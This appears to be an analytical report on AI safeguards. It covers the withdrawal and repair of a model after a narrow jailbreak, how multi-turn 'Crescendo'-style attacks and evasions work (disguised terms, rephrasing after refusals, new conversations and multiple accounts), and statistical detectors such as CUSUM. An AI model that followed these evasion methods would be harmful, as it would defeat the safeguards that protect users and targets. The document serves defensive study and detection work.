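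A hypothetical example shows why a margin helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger and blocks any that score 40 or more, and requests for a complete attack score at least 80. An attacker finds a wording that lowers any score by 25 points. A probably harmless request that scored 50 now scores 25 and gets through, but a request for a complete attack that scored 80 now scores 55 and is still blocked. To get that request through, the attacker would have to lower its score by more than 40 points. If Anthropic had set the threshold at 70 to please its customers, 11 points would have been enough.

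Anthropic recognises minor jailbreaks as well as narrow and universal ones. A minor jailbreak gets a request through the margin but no further. Anthropic classes the Amazon method as minor, and says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the time the model returned.

This kind of margin works less well when an attacker splits a job into small requests that each look harmless, as the GTG-1002 hackers did. Besides using classifiers, Anthropic trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored use for patterns of abuse, and kept customers' data for 30 days so that its staff could study any jailbreak.

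The filters' safety margin caused problems for ordinary users from the first day. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example of their strictness. The handovers also interfered with independent testing. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that Fable 5 had a fallback rate of 100% on one test, ProgramBench.

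### A narrow bypass of a dangerous model

Anthropic complied with the directive but rejected its reasoning. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model available to hundreds of millions of people. It said every company's safeguards have such weaknesses, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases.

Anthropic's best evidence came from reproducing Amazon's findings with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tested eight models on the one exploit that Fable 5 had demonstrated, and all eight could produce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, attackers gained nothing from Amazon's examples that they could not already get elsewhere.

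Government figures replied that the bypass was serious because of the underlying model. Sacks said that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be called anything but serious, and pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as one. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. This was a reply to one of the critics' complaints, that the government left GPT-5.5 alone although it could find the same flaws. The government was concerned about what else the bypass might unlock.

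The two sides were partly addressing different questions. Anthropic showed that Fable 5's answers in Amazon's tests were harmless, because weaker models gave the same ones. But Amazon had used software with flaws that were already known or that the researchers had planted. Such easy tests cannot show how much the same bypass would help with a difficult target, where the results could be worse.

Thezvi's commentary proposes an experiment that would have addressed this. Testers would take software with a real, unpatched vulnerability that Mythos had found and weaker models had missed. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would look for it using Fable 5 with the bypass, while others used weaker models. If Fable 5 did no better, the bypass would have added nothing important.

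Neither side seems to have published such a test. After working with the government and Amazon for two weeks, Anthropic said that the method "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". It gave detailed results only for the original examples, so this broader claim is less well supported.

Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said that officials had never raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass. According to thezvi, The Verge later traced the story to an incident from weeks earlier. Evidence that real attackers had used the bypass would have greatly strengthened the case for withdrawal, but the government has not published any.

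### What outside experts said

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and formerly worked on security at Microsoft, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. In her view, the researchers got Fable 5 to do the ordinary work of finding and repairing flaws, which defenders need AI to do. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* adds that the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the output into working test scripts. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, which is a reason for some caution, but she has also advised on the international agreement that governs exports of such technology.

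Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It called the Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and said that other models could do the kind of review Amazon had described. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

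That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, since other American models kept doing such research and Fable 5 itself came back. His worry about customers was better founded. He told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the US because a political decision could now cut off their AI overnight. Al Carns, a British MP, gave a similar account of hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain that had been using Fable 5.

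Some critics accepted that the government needs this kind of power. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting AI models may sometimes be justified, but only under a transparent process with consistent rules. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair process set out in law.

Many people suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused contract terms that it feared would allow autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic was fighting the label in court. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the order. Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the same administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. The motive remains unclear from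 the public record, and it does not change how dangerous the bypass was.

### The repair and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the method in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too general to help an attacker. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

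A 99% block rate still lets persistent people through. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, somebody who tried 70 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts on a classifier are not really independent, and 70 blocked requests from one account should attract attention. The 99% figure also covers only the method in the report, and a different method could succeed more often.

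Handing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 limits what the new classifier achieves, because Anthropic's own tests found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 did in the report. A blocked user may therefore get much the same answer from the weaker model. The classifier reduces risk only if the method could have obtained something more dangerous from Fable 5, which Anthropic denies. If Anthropic is right, the classifier protects the public very little, though it did help to get the controls lifted.

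The classifier also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but has not said how many more. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the flaw would only weaken the model for defenders, and the false alarms support this. She had also predicted that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed", but the block rate is evidence against that.

Anthropic can narrow the margin again as its classifiers improve. It did so for biology in August, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier to let through more harmless questions.

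Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. Anthropic reports that the researchers "agree that they [the safeguards] are extraordinarily strong". Because CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls, its agreement is some evidence of the safeguards' strength, but the wording is Anthropic's and no test results accompany it. If CAISI did think the original safeguards were that strong, the case for the withdrawal is weaker.

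The settlement covered more than the repair. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to powerful new models and began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Outsiders can't tell how much Fable 5's return depended on the new classifier and how much on these promises.

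### What else was possible on 12 June

Once the directive arrived at 5:21 pm, Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model. A milder response would have been possible only before then, or if the government had written a different order. The table gives estimates of which measures were ready that day, based on the controls Anthropic had already built.

| Measure | Available on 12 June? | Main drawback |
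|---|---|---|
| Pass every request to examine or repair code to Opus 4.8 | Probably within hours, since the handover already existed | Programmers lose Fable 5 for much of their work |
| Search the logs for the method and suspend suspicious accounts | Yes, for Fable 5's first three days | Honest programmers make similar requests |
| Restrict Fable 5 to organisations that Anthropic had already vetted | Perhaps within a day | Nearly everyone loses Fable 5 |
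| Train a classifier for the method | No, this came during the suspension | Leaves the method open in the meantime |
| Take Fable 5 offline voluntarily while testing the method | Yes | Everyone loses Fable 5, but possibly for only a few days |

Sacks's two options, fixing the bypass and withdrawing the model, were therefore not equally practical. Anthropic could not have trained and tested a careful classifier in 90 minutes, but it could have made a crude repair by sending a whole category of work to Opus 4.8. People could still have gotten the answers in Amazon's report, because Opus 4.8 could give them too. But the repair would have blocked most of what Fable 5 might have added to those answers, which was what worried the government. Anthropic does not report offering this repair.

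The crude repair, blocking all requests about code, looks like the best of these measures. It would have removed Fable 5's main advantage for programmers but let people keep using the model for everything else. It would also have given both sides time to run a test with difficult targets. The classifiers would still have had to recognise every request about code, including disguised ones. They would not have done this perfectly, but it would have been easier than identifying which code requests were dangerous.

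The government's case for acting that day depended on how likely the method was to unlock more than Amazon had shown. Suppose that leaving open a route to Mythos-level hacking for two days would do 99 times as much harm as a needless two-day suspension. The rule from the start of this report then favours suspension once the probability passes 1%. If the harm were only nine times as great, the threshold would be 10%. On Friday morning officials knew little about the method, and an estimate of a few per cent was not absurd. A short suspension can be defended on those terms, but the argument gets weaker with each day of testing that finds nothing worse.

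Withdrawing Fable 5 on 12 June was also less disruptive than it would have been months later. The model was three days old, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and many users could go back to the one they had used the week before. The order was abrupt, as critics say, but the loss of service alone did limited damage in the first few days.

Even thezvi, who thinks there was no real jailbreak, argues that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when the government asked, then disputed the reasons. He wants companies to be in the habit of complying first because a later request might concern a real emergency. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved "to fix or pause access".

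If so, a voluntary pause would have been worthwhile. It would have taken the model offline for two days, whereas the suspension that followed lasted 18. A pause therefore means fewer days offline on average if the chance of a compulsory suspension is above 2/18, or about 11%, and after the 1 pm call the chance was surely higher. But this comparison assumes that Anthropic could have restored the model after two days. Officials who distrusted the company might have insisted on approving its return anyway. They would also have learned that a phone call without evidence was enough to remove a competitor's or critic's product.

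The government also had milder options. The open letter asked for "appropriate time given to remediate", according to Defense One (2026). A deadline of a few days, with a crude repair in the meantime, would have met that request without ignoring the risk. The case for suspending Mythos 5 was even weaker, because the bypass got around safeguards in Fable 5, and the organisations using Mythos 5 had Anthropic's permission to look for vulnerabilities. Suspending their access did nothing about the bypass and interrupted their defensive work for two weeks, until the government let some of the American organisations resume on 26 June.

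## Detecting a conversation that is being steered towards harm

Fable 5's classifiers had a wide safety margin so that they would still flag a dangerous request that was somewhat disguised. A patient user can sometimes get around such classifiers by asking a series of questions, each a short step from the last. No single request is dangerous, and the harm is visible only to someone who reads the whole conversation.

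### Crescendo

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), a paper from Microsoft, describes the best-known demonstration of such steering, a method called Crescendo. The user opens with an innocent question related to the forbidden task, then repeatedly asks the model to build on what it has just written. The model supplies most of the harmful material, and the user mainly points back to it. An automated version made ten attempts at each of 50 forbidden tasks. It got GPT-4 to carry out 49 of them at least once, with an average success rate of 56%.

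The researchers also measured how much the earlier steps matter, using Meta's Llama 2 model and a three-step conversation about swearing. The last request had a 99.9% chance of success after both earlier steps, but only 17.3% without the first. When the last request named the swear word instead of referring back to it, its chance fell below 1%. In this test, at least, the wording a filter would be least likely to flag was also the most likely to work.

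Microsoft said on its security blog that its standard prompt filters could not detect Crescendo, because no single message was a threat. It then gave its existing detectors the earlier conversation as well as the newest message. This alone made Crescendo significantly less effective, although Microsoft published no figure. Crescendo usually needs fewer than ten turns. The five-turn cap on Bing chat in 2023 would therefore have cut some attempts short, but the later 30-turn limit would not.

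Newer models still have this weakness. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Cisco, a maker of network equipment, tested 15 models from five companies. Depending on the model, single-prompt attacks succeeded 2% to 65% of the time and multi-turn attacks 8% to 88% of the time. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, the tests covered about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations. Cisco also found that turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88% to 43%.

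Some of this gap may come from persistence, since an attacker with ten turns also has ten chances. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) cites research in which a multi-turn attack worked about as well as repeating single-turn attacks. Success after k attempts followed the curve

S(k) = A − B·e^(−ck)

where A, B and c are constants. The chance of success rises quickly at first and then levels off. The paper concludes that a detector should mainly look for persistence rather than escalation. The Llama 2 experiment suggests otherwise, because the same final request did far better after the right preparation. A detector probably needs to look for both.

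### What a detector can measure

A detector can first score each reply together with the messages that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who told Claude to refer to chemicals as food flavourings. The reply alone looks something like a recipe, but a classifier that also reads the prompt can identify the ingredients. The earlier system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) was vulnerable to this attack because it had separate filters for prompts and replies. Anthropic's newer classifier reads the prompt first, then checks the reply in short batches as the model writes it, so it can stop a reply partway through.

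Anthropic invited people to attack both designs. They found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the old one and two in 226,000 against the new one, which is about half the rate. At the old rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 queries, so the improvement could partly be luck.

The detector can then add up the risk over the conversation. A common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954. After each turn the detector updates a running total:

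new total = max(0, old total + risk of this turn − allowance)

The allowance is roughly the risk score of an ordinary turn, so the total stays near zero in a harmless conversation. A series of slightly suspicious turns pushes the total up until it passes a set limit and raises an alarm.

Drift from the opening subject is another signal. Software can measure it by turning each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings, and comparing the newest embedding with the first. Drift is weak evidence by itself because people often change the subject. Measuring it can also miss a Crescendo attack, which starts close to its target. A change in the kind of request, such as from the history of something to instructions for making it, may be more informative than a change of subject.

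Finally, the detector can count how often a user sends a similar request straight after a refusal. Russinovich and colleagues' tool deleted each refused question from the conversation and tried another wording, up to ten times, and some chat products let users do the same by editing a message. A detector that reads only the current conversation would miss those refusals, so the operator needs complete logs. Honest users also rephrase when a filter blocks them by mistake, so a stricter filter produces more of these false signals.

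Prompt injection can steer a conversation too, as *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) points out, so the detector should also score the web pages and files that the system reads.

### An invented example

Suppose a user wants a chatbot to write anonymous messages that will frighten a colleague. All scores run from 0 to 1. The single-message rule blocks any message that scores 0.80 or more by itself. The cumulative rule takes each turn's score in context, subtracts an allowance of 0.20, and adds the result to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 1.00.

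| Turn | What the user asks for | Message alone | In context | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advice about a colleague who takes credit for his work | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | Common reasons for leaving a job | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 3 | What makes an anonymous message upsetting | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4 | A story about someone who sends such messages (the chatbot leaves out their text) | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
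| 5 | The text of the messages, supposedly for a training course | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| 6 | A version that fits the colleague from the first question | 0.15 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 7 | An added threat about her children | 0.85 | 0.95 | 2.55 |

The chatbot does serious harm at turn 6, when it writes a message for a real victim. The cumulative rule acts at turn 5. The single-message rule acts at turn 7, when the user already has what he wanted. A classifier that blocked any turn scoring 0.80 in context would act at turn 6, which is soon enough only if it checks the reply before the user sees it. The cumulative rule gives the operator one more turn, and a second chance if the classifier misses.

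An innocent conversation can also trigger the cumulative rule. A nurse's questions about overdoses might each score 0.25. They never get worse, but the total grows by 0.05 each turn and reaches 1.00 at turn 20. Raising the allowance to 0.30 would prevent this false alarm, but it would also delay the alarm in the example above from turn 5 to turn 6.

### Results from detection studies

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how early a detector gives its warning. Its system converts the AI model's internal signals into a risk score and keeps a running total. If the total is high but inconclusive, the system simulates the next three turns with a hostile user and with an innocent one, and raises an alarm if the two simulations differ enough.

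On the largest of three test collections, the alarm came an average of 1.11 turns before the harmful reply. Each of five filters that judged turns separately raised the alarm too late on average. Without the simulation, the average warning fell to 0.53 turns. Without the running total, the alarm came earlier, 1.49 turns before the harmful reply, but false alarms rose from 7.9% to 13.8%.

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compared the same detector with and without the user's earlier messages, which helps to show what the earlier conversation adds. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) gives an idea of how often detectors flag innocent people, because it ran several of them on about 1,000 ordinary conversations of 2 to 16 user turns.

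| Study | Test data | Attacks detected | False alarms | Timing of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeDream* | XGuard-Train, about 30,000 attacks plus matching innocent conversations | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns before the harmful reply |
| *Contrastive Prototype Structures*, newest message only | TomGibbs, recorded conversations | 93.7% | 51.2% | Not given |
| *Contrastive Prototype Structures*, with earlier messages | The same | 95.8% | 22.0% | Not given |
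| *Stateful Guardrails*, two versions of its trained detector | Ordinary shared chats | Set to detect 90% on separate attack data | 0% to 20% | Not given |

The detection rates are not directly comparable. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some datasets count every attempt as a jailbreak, while others count only those in which the model complied.

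The TomGibbs percentages are consistent with a test of 224 conversations, 82 of them innocent. If that was the test, adding the earlier messages cut false alarms from 42 to 18 and missed attacks from 9 to 6. The drop in false alarms is too large to be chance, but the drop in missed attacks could easily be.

The false alarm rates may be higher in real use. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write their innocent conversations on the same topics as the attacks, which stopped the detector from relying on the topic. But they replaced any conversation in which a classifier flagged a turn, so the borderline cases were missing. The attacks averaged about five turns and the innocent conversations were about as long, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms in hour-long chats.

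*Stateful Guardrails* used more realistic conversations, though it removed those containing known unsafe words, which might exclude one like the nurse's. False alarms depended heavily on the alarm limit. One simpler detector, with a limit tuned on a different collection, flagged all 120 innocent conversations in a sample. The best version flagged none of about 1,000, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 per million conversations.

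Attacks are also rare, which makes any single alarm weak evidence. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector performs as *SafeDream* did on XGuard-Train. Among 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 89 of the 100 attacks and flag about 7,900 harmless conversations. About 1% of its alarms would be for real attacks.

### Checking twice, and testing whole conversations

Anthropic reduces this problem by checking suspicious exchanges twice. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a detector that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal signals during every reply. It passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a stronger classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long background trial in December 2025. Kumari reports in *Explained* that OpenAI is developing a similar detector, which can interrupt a reply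 or stop the model from using a tool.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. No attacker found a universal jailbreak that made the system answer all eight test questions in the detail an unprotected model would give. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks in an earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

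These classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They assess replies in the context of the conversation, but the published design includes no running total across turns. Anthropic gives no separate figures for attacks that build up slowly, so the results do not show how well the system would catch someone steering a conversation towards fraud or harassment.

Anthropic has called for more testing of long conversations. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a paper that the company published on 13 November 2026. Its example is a user who presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative looking for a well-off partner. Each question may seem harmless, but the whole conversation suggests that the user wants to target vulnerable people.

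Anthropic recommends testing a model by having a second AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. This standard is demanding, since a model that slips on 1% of turns, independently each time, would fail about 18% of 20-turn conversations. It is still reasonable, because a user needs only one harmful reply.

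Simulated users would also make tests of detectors more realistic. *Contrastive Prototype Structures* replayed recorded conversations, so the attacker never reacted to the detector. A real attacker who gets a refusal at turn 5 may try something else at turn 6. Anthropic's paper also recommends that tests count unnecessary refusals, since a model that refuses every request about suicide would score well on refusals but fail people who need help.

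### Retraining a filter after the first attacks

Even a good detector will miss new methods, so operators also need to learn quickly from the attacks that succeed. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a filter could learn to block a whole type of attack from very few examples. They used six types of jailbreak, including Crescendo, against three models.

The researchers gave each defence one successful example of each type of attack. Another AI model then wrote about 1,000 imitations of each example, making different harmful requests. The best defence retrained an existing prompt filter on the examples, the imitations and a set of harmless questions. This cut the success rate of the same types of attack by more than 99%. When the researchers altered the attacks, for instance by encoding the messages, the retrained filter still cut success by about 94%, with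 only a small rise in refusals of harmless questions.

Most of the benefit came from the imitations. Attacks on the retrained filter succeeded 12% of the time on average without them, and about 1.3% of the time with the full set. The operator can therefore train a filter without waiting for hundreds of real attacks.

The experiment measured speed by the number of examples, not in hours. In practice, an operator also needs time to find the first successful attack and to test and release the new filter. Peng and colleagues assumed that the operator could recognise a jailbroken reply after sending it. Tay's and Grok's operators seem to have lost time or failed to act at that step. Peng and colleagues also warned that attackers who know how the retraining works might design attacks to get around it.

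Anthropic later used the same idea in practice when it repaired Fable 5 in June 2026, based on a single report from Amazon. The block rate Anthropic reports is close to the laboratory result. One report was enough to train the new classifier, but the repair was not instant, and the model was offline during the training.

### How long to watch a suspicious conversation

These results support watching a single conversation for a turn or two, but not for hours. *SafeDream*'s warning came only about one turn before the harmful reply, so an operator that waits for a person to read the conversation will usually act too late. Software has to hold the next reply or check it more strictly until someone has read the conversation.

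The first alarm justifies only a mild step, because few of these alarms are real. In the example of 100,000 conversations, suppose a slower second check clears 99% of the flagged innocent conversations and keeps 90% of the detected attacks. About 80 attacks and 79 innocent conversations would remain, and most innocent users would notice at most a short delay. The operator could then reasonably block the next reply in the remaining conversations, since about half of them are attacks. Suspending all of those accounts would punish about one innocent person for each attacker.

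Once the second check confirms an attack, the operator gains little by letting the conversation continue. *Rapid Response* found that more examples improve most defences, but the best one worked well after one example of each type of attack. The operator can stop the conversation, keep the record and generate its own variations of the attack. Anthropic's investigation of GTG-1002 was quite different because there was a network of accounts to find.

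Peng and colleagues make an exception for subjects on which one reply can do grave harm. There the operator should block a suspicious reply at once and accept more false alarms. For insults or swearing, the operator can let a doubtful reply through and use the result to improve the filter.

### Long innocent conversations, split accounts and privacy

These detectors are most likely to harm people with legitimate reasons to discuss disturbing subjects. Crime novelists, nurses and victims of abuse may spend an hour on material that would raise anyone's risk score. An operator can reduce the harm by gradually giving older messages less weight in the total score and by testing the detector on long conversations of this kind. It should also choose a response that fits the subject, because cutting off someone who has gradually begun to talk about suicide could do more damage than letting the conversation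 continue.

An attacker can get around a running total by starting a new conversation, which resets the total to zero, and pasting in whatever he has already obtained. An operator can carry part of the total over between conversations on the same account, but this fails when the attacker uses several accounts, as the GTG-1002 hackers did. Detecting an attack spread across accounts requires alarms that compare activity across the whole deployment.

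Linking conversations and accounts also means keeping more information about everyone. Most of the people whose conversations an operator stores and compares will have done nothing wrong, and the detector is most sensitive to subjects such as health, sex and violence, which users most want to keep private. The operator could protect users better by keeping only the running total and deleting the text, but then a reviewer could not see why the alarm went off, and a user appealing a suspension would have no record to cite. A reasonable compromise is to delete the text of unflagged conversations quickly and keep flagged ones for a short, published period, although with a false alarm rate of 8% the operator would still store many innocent conversations.

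## Telling a pattern from isolated failures across a deployment

A chatbot that holds a million conversations a day will give some bad replies even when nobody is attacking it. If its classifiers normally flagged 0.1% of conversations, staff would see about 1,000 flags on an ordinary day, and one more would be little evidence of an attack. To recognise an attack, they have to notice that flags have become more frequent, and they need to be fairly sure of this before restricting the service for everyone.

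Statisticians call this problem change detection. It comes from factory quality control, where an inspector has to notice when a machine starts making more faulty parts.

### The cumulative sum test

The CUSUM total that can track risk within one conversation also works across a whole deployment. The operator keeps a single total, S, and updates it after every conversation:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + log-likelihood ratio)

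The likelihood ratio is the probability of the latest result during an attack divided by its probability in normal use. In the simplest version, the result is whether a classifier flagged the conversation. Taking the logarithm turns the ratio into points the operator can add up. A flag adds points because flags are more common during an attack, and a clean conversation takes a few away. When the total S reaches a threshold h, the system raises an alarm.

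In normal use the total keeps falling back to zero, and the formula stops it from going any lower. Without that floor, a quiet month would push S far below zero, and an attack would have to raise it all the way back up before anyone noticed. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a textbook chapter on these methods, contrasts CUSUM with an older method of Shewhart's, which is simpler but uses only the latest result instead of adding up earlier ones too.

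By choosing h, the operator trades false alarms against detection delay. The chapter gives a bound for the false alarms and an approximation for the delay:

average conversations between false alarms ≥ e^h

average detection delay ≈ h / D

D is the average number of points a conversation adds during an attack. Raising h multiplies the time between false alarms but only adds to the delay, so operators can make false alarms rarer without adding much delay.

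*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no test gives the shortest delay for every starting time of an attack. In 1971 Lorden proposed comparing tests by their worst-case delay, given the same limit on false alarms. He showed that CUSUM comes close to the best possible result when false alarms are very rare. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) credits Moustakides with later proving that CUSUM is exactly the best by this standard. The proof assumes that results are independent and that the operator knows both the normal rate and the rate under attack, and neither assumption is quite true of a chatbot.

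### A worked example

Suppose classifiers flag 0.1% of conversations in normal use and 0.5% during an attack. Each flag then adds ln(0.005/0.001), or about 1.61 points, to the running total, and each clean conversation subtracts about 0.004, so it takes about 400 clean conversations to offset one flag. In normal use, flags average one per 1,000 conversations, so the total usually returns to zero before the next one. During the attack, they average one per 200, so the total climbs.

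The average gain per conversation during the attack is

D = 0.005 × 1.609 − 0.995 × 0.00401 ≈ 0.00406

If the operator sets h at ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, false alarms average at most one per million conversations. Detection takes roughly 3,400 conversations (13.8 / 0.00406), which would include 17 flags. About three of those would have occurred without any attack.

| Alarm rule | Conversations between false alarms | Conversations needed to detect the attack | Flags by then |
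|---|---|---|---|
| At the first flag | 1,000 | 200 | 1 |
| CUSUM, h = ln(1,000) | At least 1,000; probably about 700,000 | 1,700 | 8 or 9 |
| CUSUM, h = ln(1,000,000) | At least 1 million; probably about 700 million | 3,400 | 17 |

The guaranteed interval between false alarms, e^h, is very conservative for flags this rare. A closer calculation for these rates gives an interval about 700 times as long. An operator that can accept a false alarm every 700,000 conversations could therefore set h at ln(1,000) and detect the attack in half the time. The operator would do better to simulate its own traffic than to rely on the guarantee.

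The time it takes to accumulate 3,400 conversations depends on how busy the service is. A chatbot with a million conversations a day reaches that number in about five minutes. At Tay's average of 100 tweets a minute, 3,400 tweets would have taken 34 minutes. A shop's assistant with 500 conversations a day would need about a week, so a small operator can't rely on counting and has to read the individual flags.

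The delay also depends on how intense the attack is. If 5% of conversations produced flags, the same test would raise the alarm after about 180 conversations. If only 0.2% did, the total would tend to fall, because each flag offsets the decrease from only 400 clean conversations and there would be one flag every 500 conversations on average. The test would then raise the alarm only after a chance run of flags, which would take about 180,000 conversations on average.

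### Seventeen insults and seventeen weapon recipes

By the time the alarm goes off, users have already received most of the harmful outputs that triggered it. Most operators could accept 17 insults in order to be sure that the failures form a pattern, but even one set of workable instructions for a weapon could cause a catastrophe.

An operator should keep a separate total for each type of harm, with a much lower threshold for the dangerous types. For weapons, the operator can hold the reply and alert a person at the first flag. This is practical only if false alarms are rare. Suppose the weapons classifier wrongly flags one conversation in 100,000. On a service with a million conversations a day, staff would get ten false alarms daily, which they could check. Treating every insult the same way would give them 1,000 false alarms a day.

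Separate thresholds account for how dangerous an output is without changing the points, which measure how strongly a flag suggests an attack. A more dangerous output does not make the flag stronger evidence, so adding extra points for danger to a single total would mean the guarantee about false alarms no longer holds.

### Small attacks on a large service

On a big service, many innocent users can hide a small group of attackers. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, and classifiers normally flag 0.1% of them. If attackers add 1,000 abusive conversations in a day and the classifiers flag them all, the overall flag rate rises to 0.2%, and the test in the example would take about four hours on average to detect the increase.

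Suppose all the attackers use accounts less than a week old, and such accounts have 20,000 of the day's conversations. Within that group, the rate rises to about 5%. A separate total for new accounts would set off the alarm after about 180 of their conversations, which would take 13 minutes. The operator can also keep separate totals for each language, country or feature.

Each extra total can also trigger false alarms. Ten totals would produce about ten times as many per conversation in each group, but the operator can offset this by raising every threshold by ln(10), or 2.3 points. That would delay detection by about 570 conversations in the worked example.

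### Signals that come before the flags

An operator can also watch for signs of an attack other than flagged outputs. The order below is an estimate based largely on Tay and the fake Taylor Swift images of 2024.

| Signal | When it tends to appear | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Threads on forums that organise abuse, and visitors arriving through links from them | Weeks to hours before the harm spreads | People often discuss breaking chatbots and get nowhere |
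| A burst of new accounts | Shortly before the attack or as it begins | An advertisement or a news story |
| Clusters of similar prompts from different accounts | Within minutes of a method spreading | A school assignment or a popular joke |
| More classifier flags | Once harmful outputs have begun | A change to the classifier |
| User reports | Minutes to hours after the first harm | An unpopular change to the product |
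| Screenshots on social networks | Usually last | Old or faked screenshots |

In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) reports that Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found that 4chan users had held daily contests for weeks to find words that got past the filters of popular image generators. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* adds that one thread named the targeted tools, including Microsoft Designer and OpenAI's DALL-E. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* quotes reporting by 404 Media that the images appeared in a Telegram group a day before they spread widely on X.

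An operator reading the forum could have learned about the method weeks before the scandal. But Graphika worked backwards from a known scandal, and someone watching such forums beforehand would also have found many contests that led to nothing. A thread is a good reason to test the filters against the wording people are sharing, but not to restrict the service.

Tay's first day followed a similar order, with the forum thread, then the shared trick, then the public complaint. Inside the service, the most useful signal would have been similar prompts.

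When attackers vary the wording, software can still find clusters of similar prompts by comparing their embeddings. It can count how many accounts have recently sent something similar and compare that number with an ordinary day's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless by itself, but Anthropic identified the pattern when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In one campaign, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests at coordinated times.

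The average account in that case sent fewer than 700 requests, which a busy programmer might also send, so per-account limits would have missed many of the accounts. Copying a model's abilities is a different offence from provoking harmful replies, but an organised group would leave many of the same traces whichever it was doing.

An early sign of an attack can justify a lower alarm threshold. The *Quickest Change Detection* chapter describes a test by the mathematician Shiryaev that starts from an estimate of how likely a change is and updates it with each result. The same idea works with CUSUM. If a forum thread makes an attack 100 times more likely, the operator can reasonably lower h by ln(100), or 4.6 points. In the worked example, the alarm would then come after 11 flags instead of 17, about 1,100 conversations sooner. The operator should not lower h again for each new account that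 the thread brings in, since that would count the same evidence twice.

### A rollback after good test results

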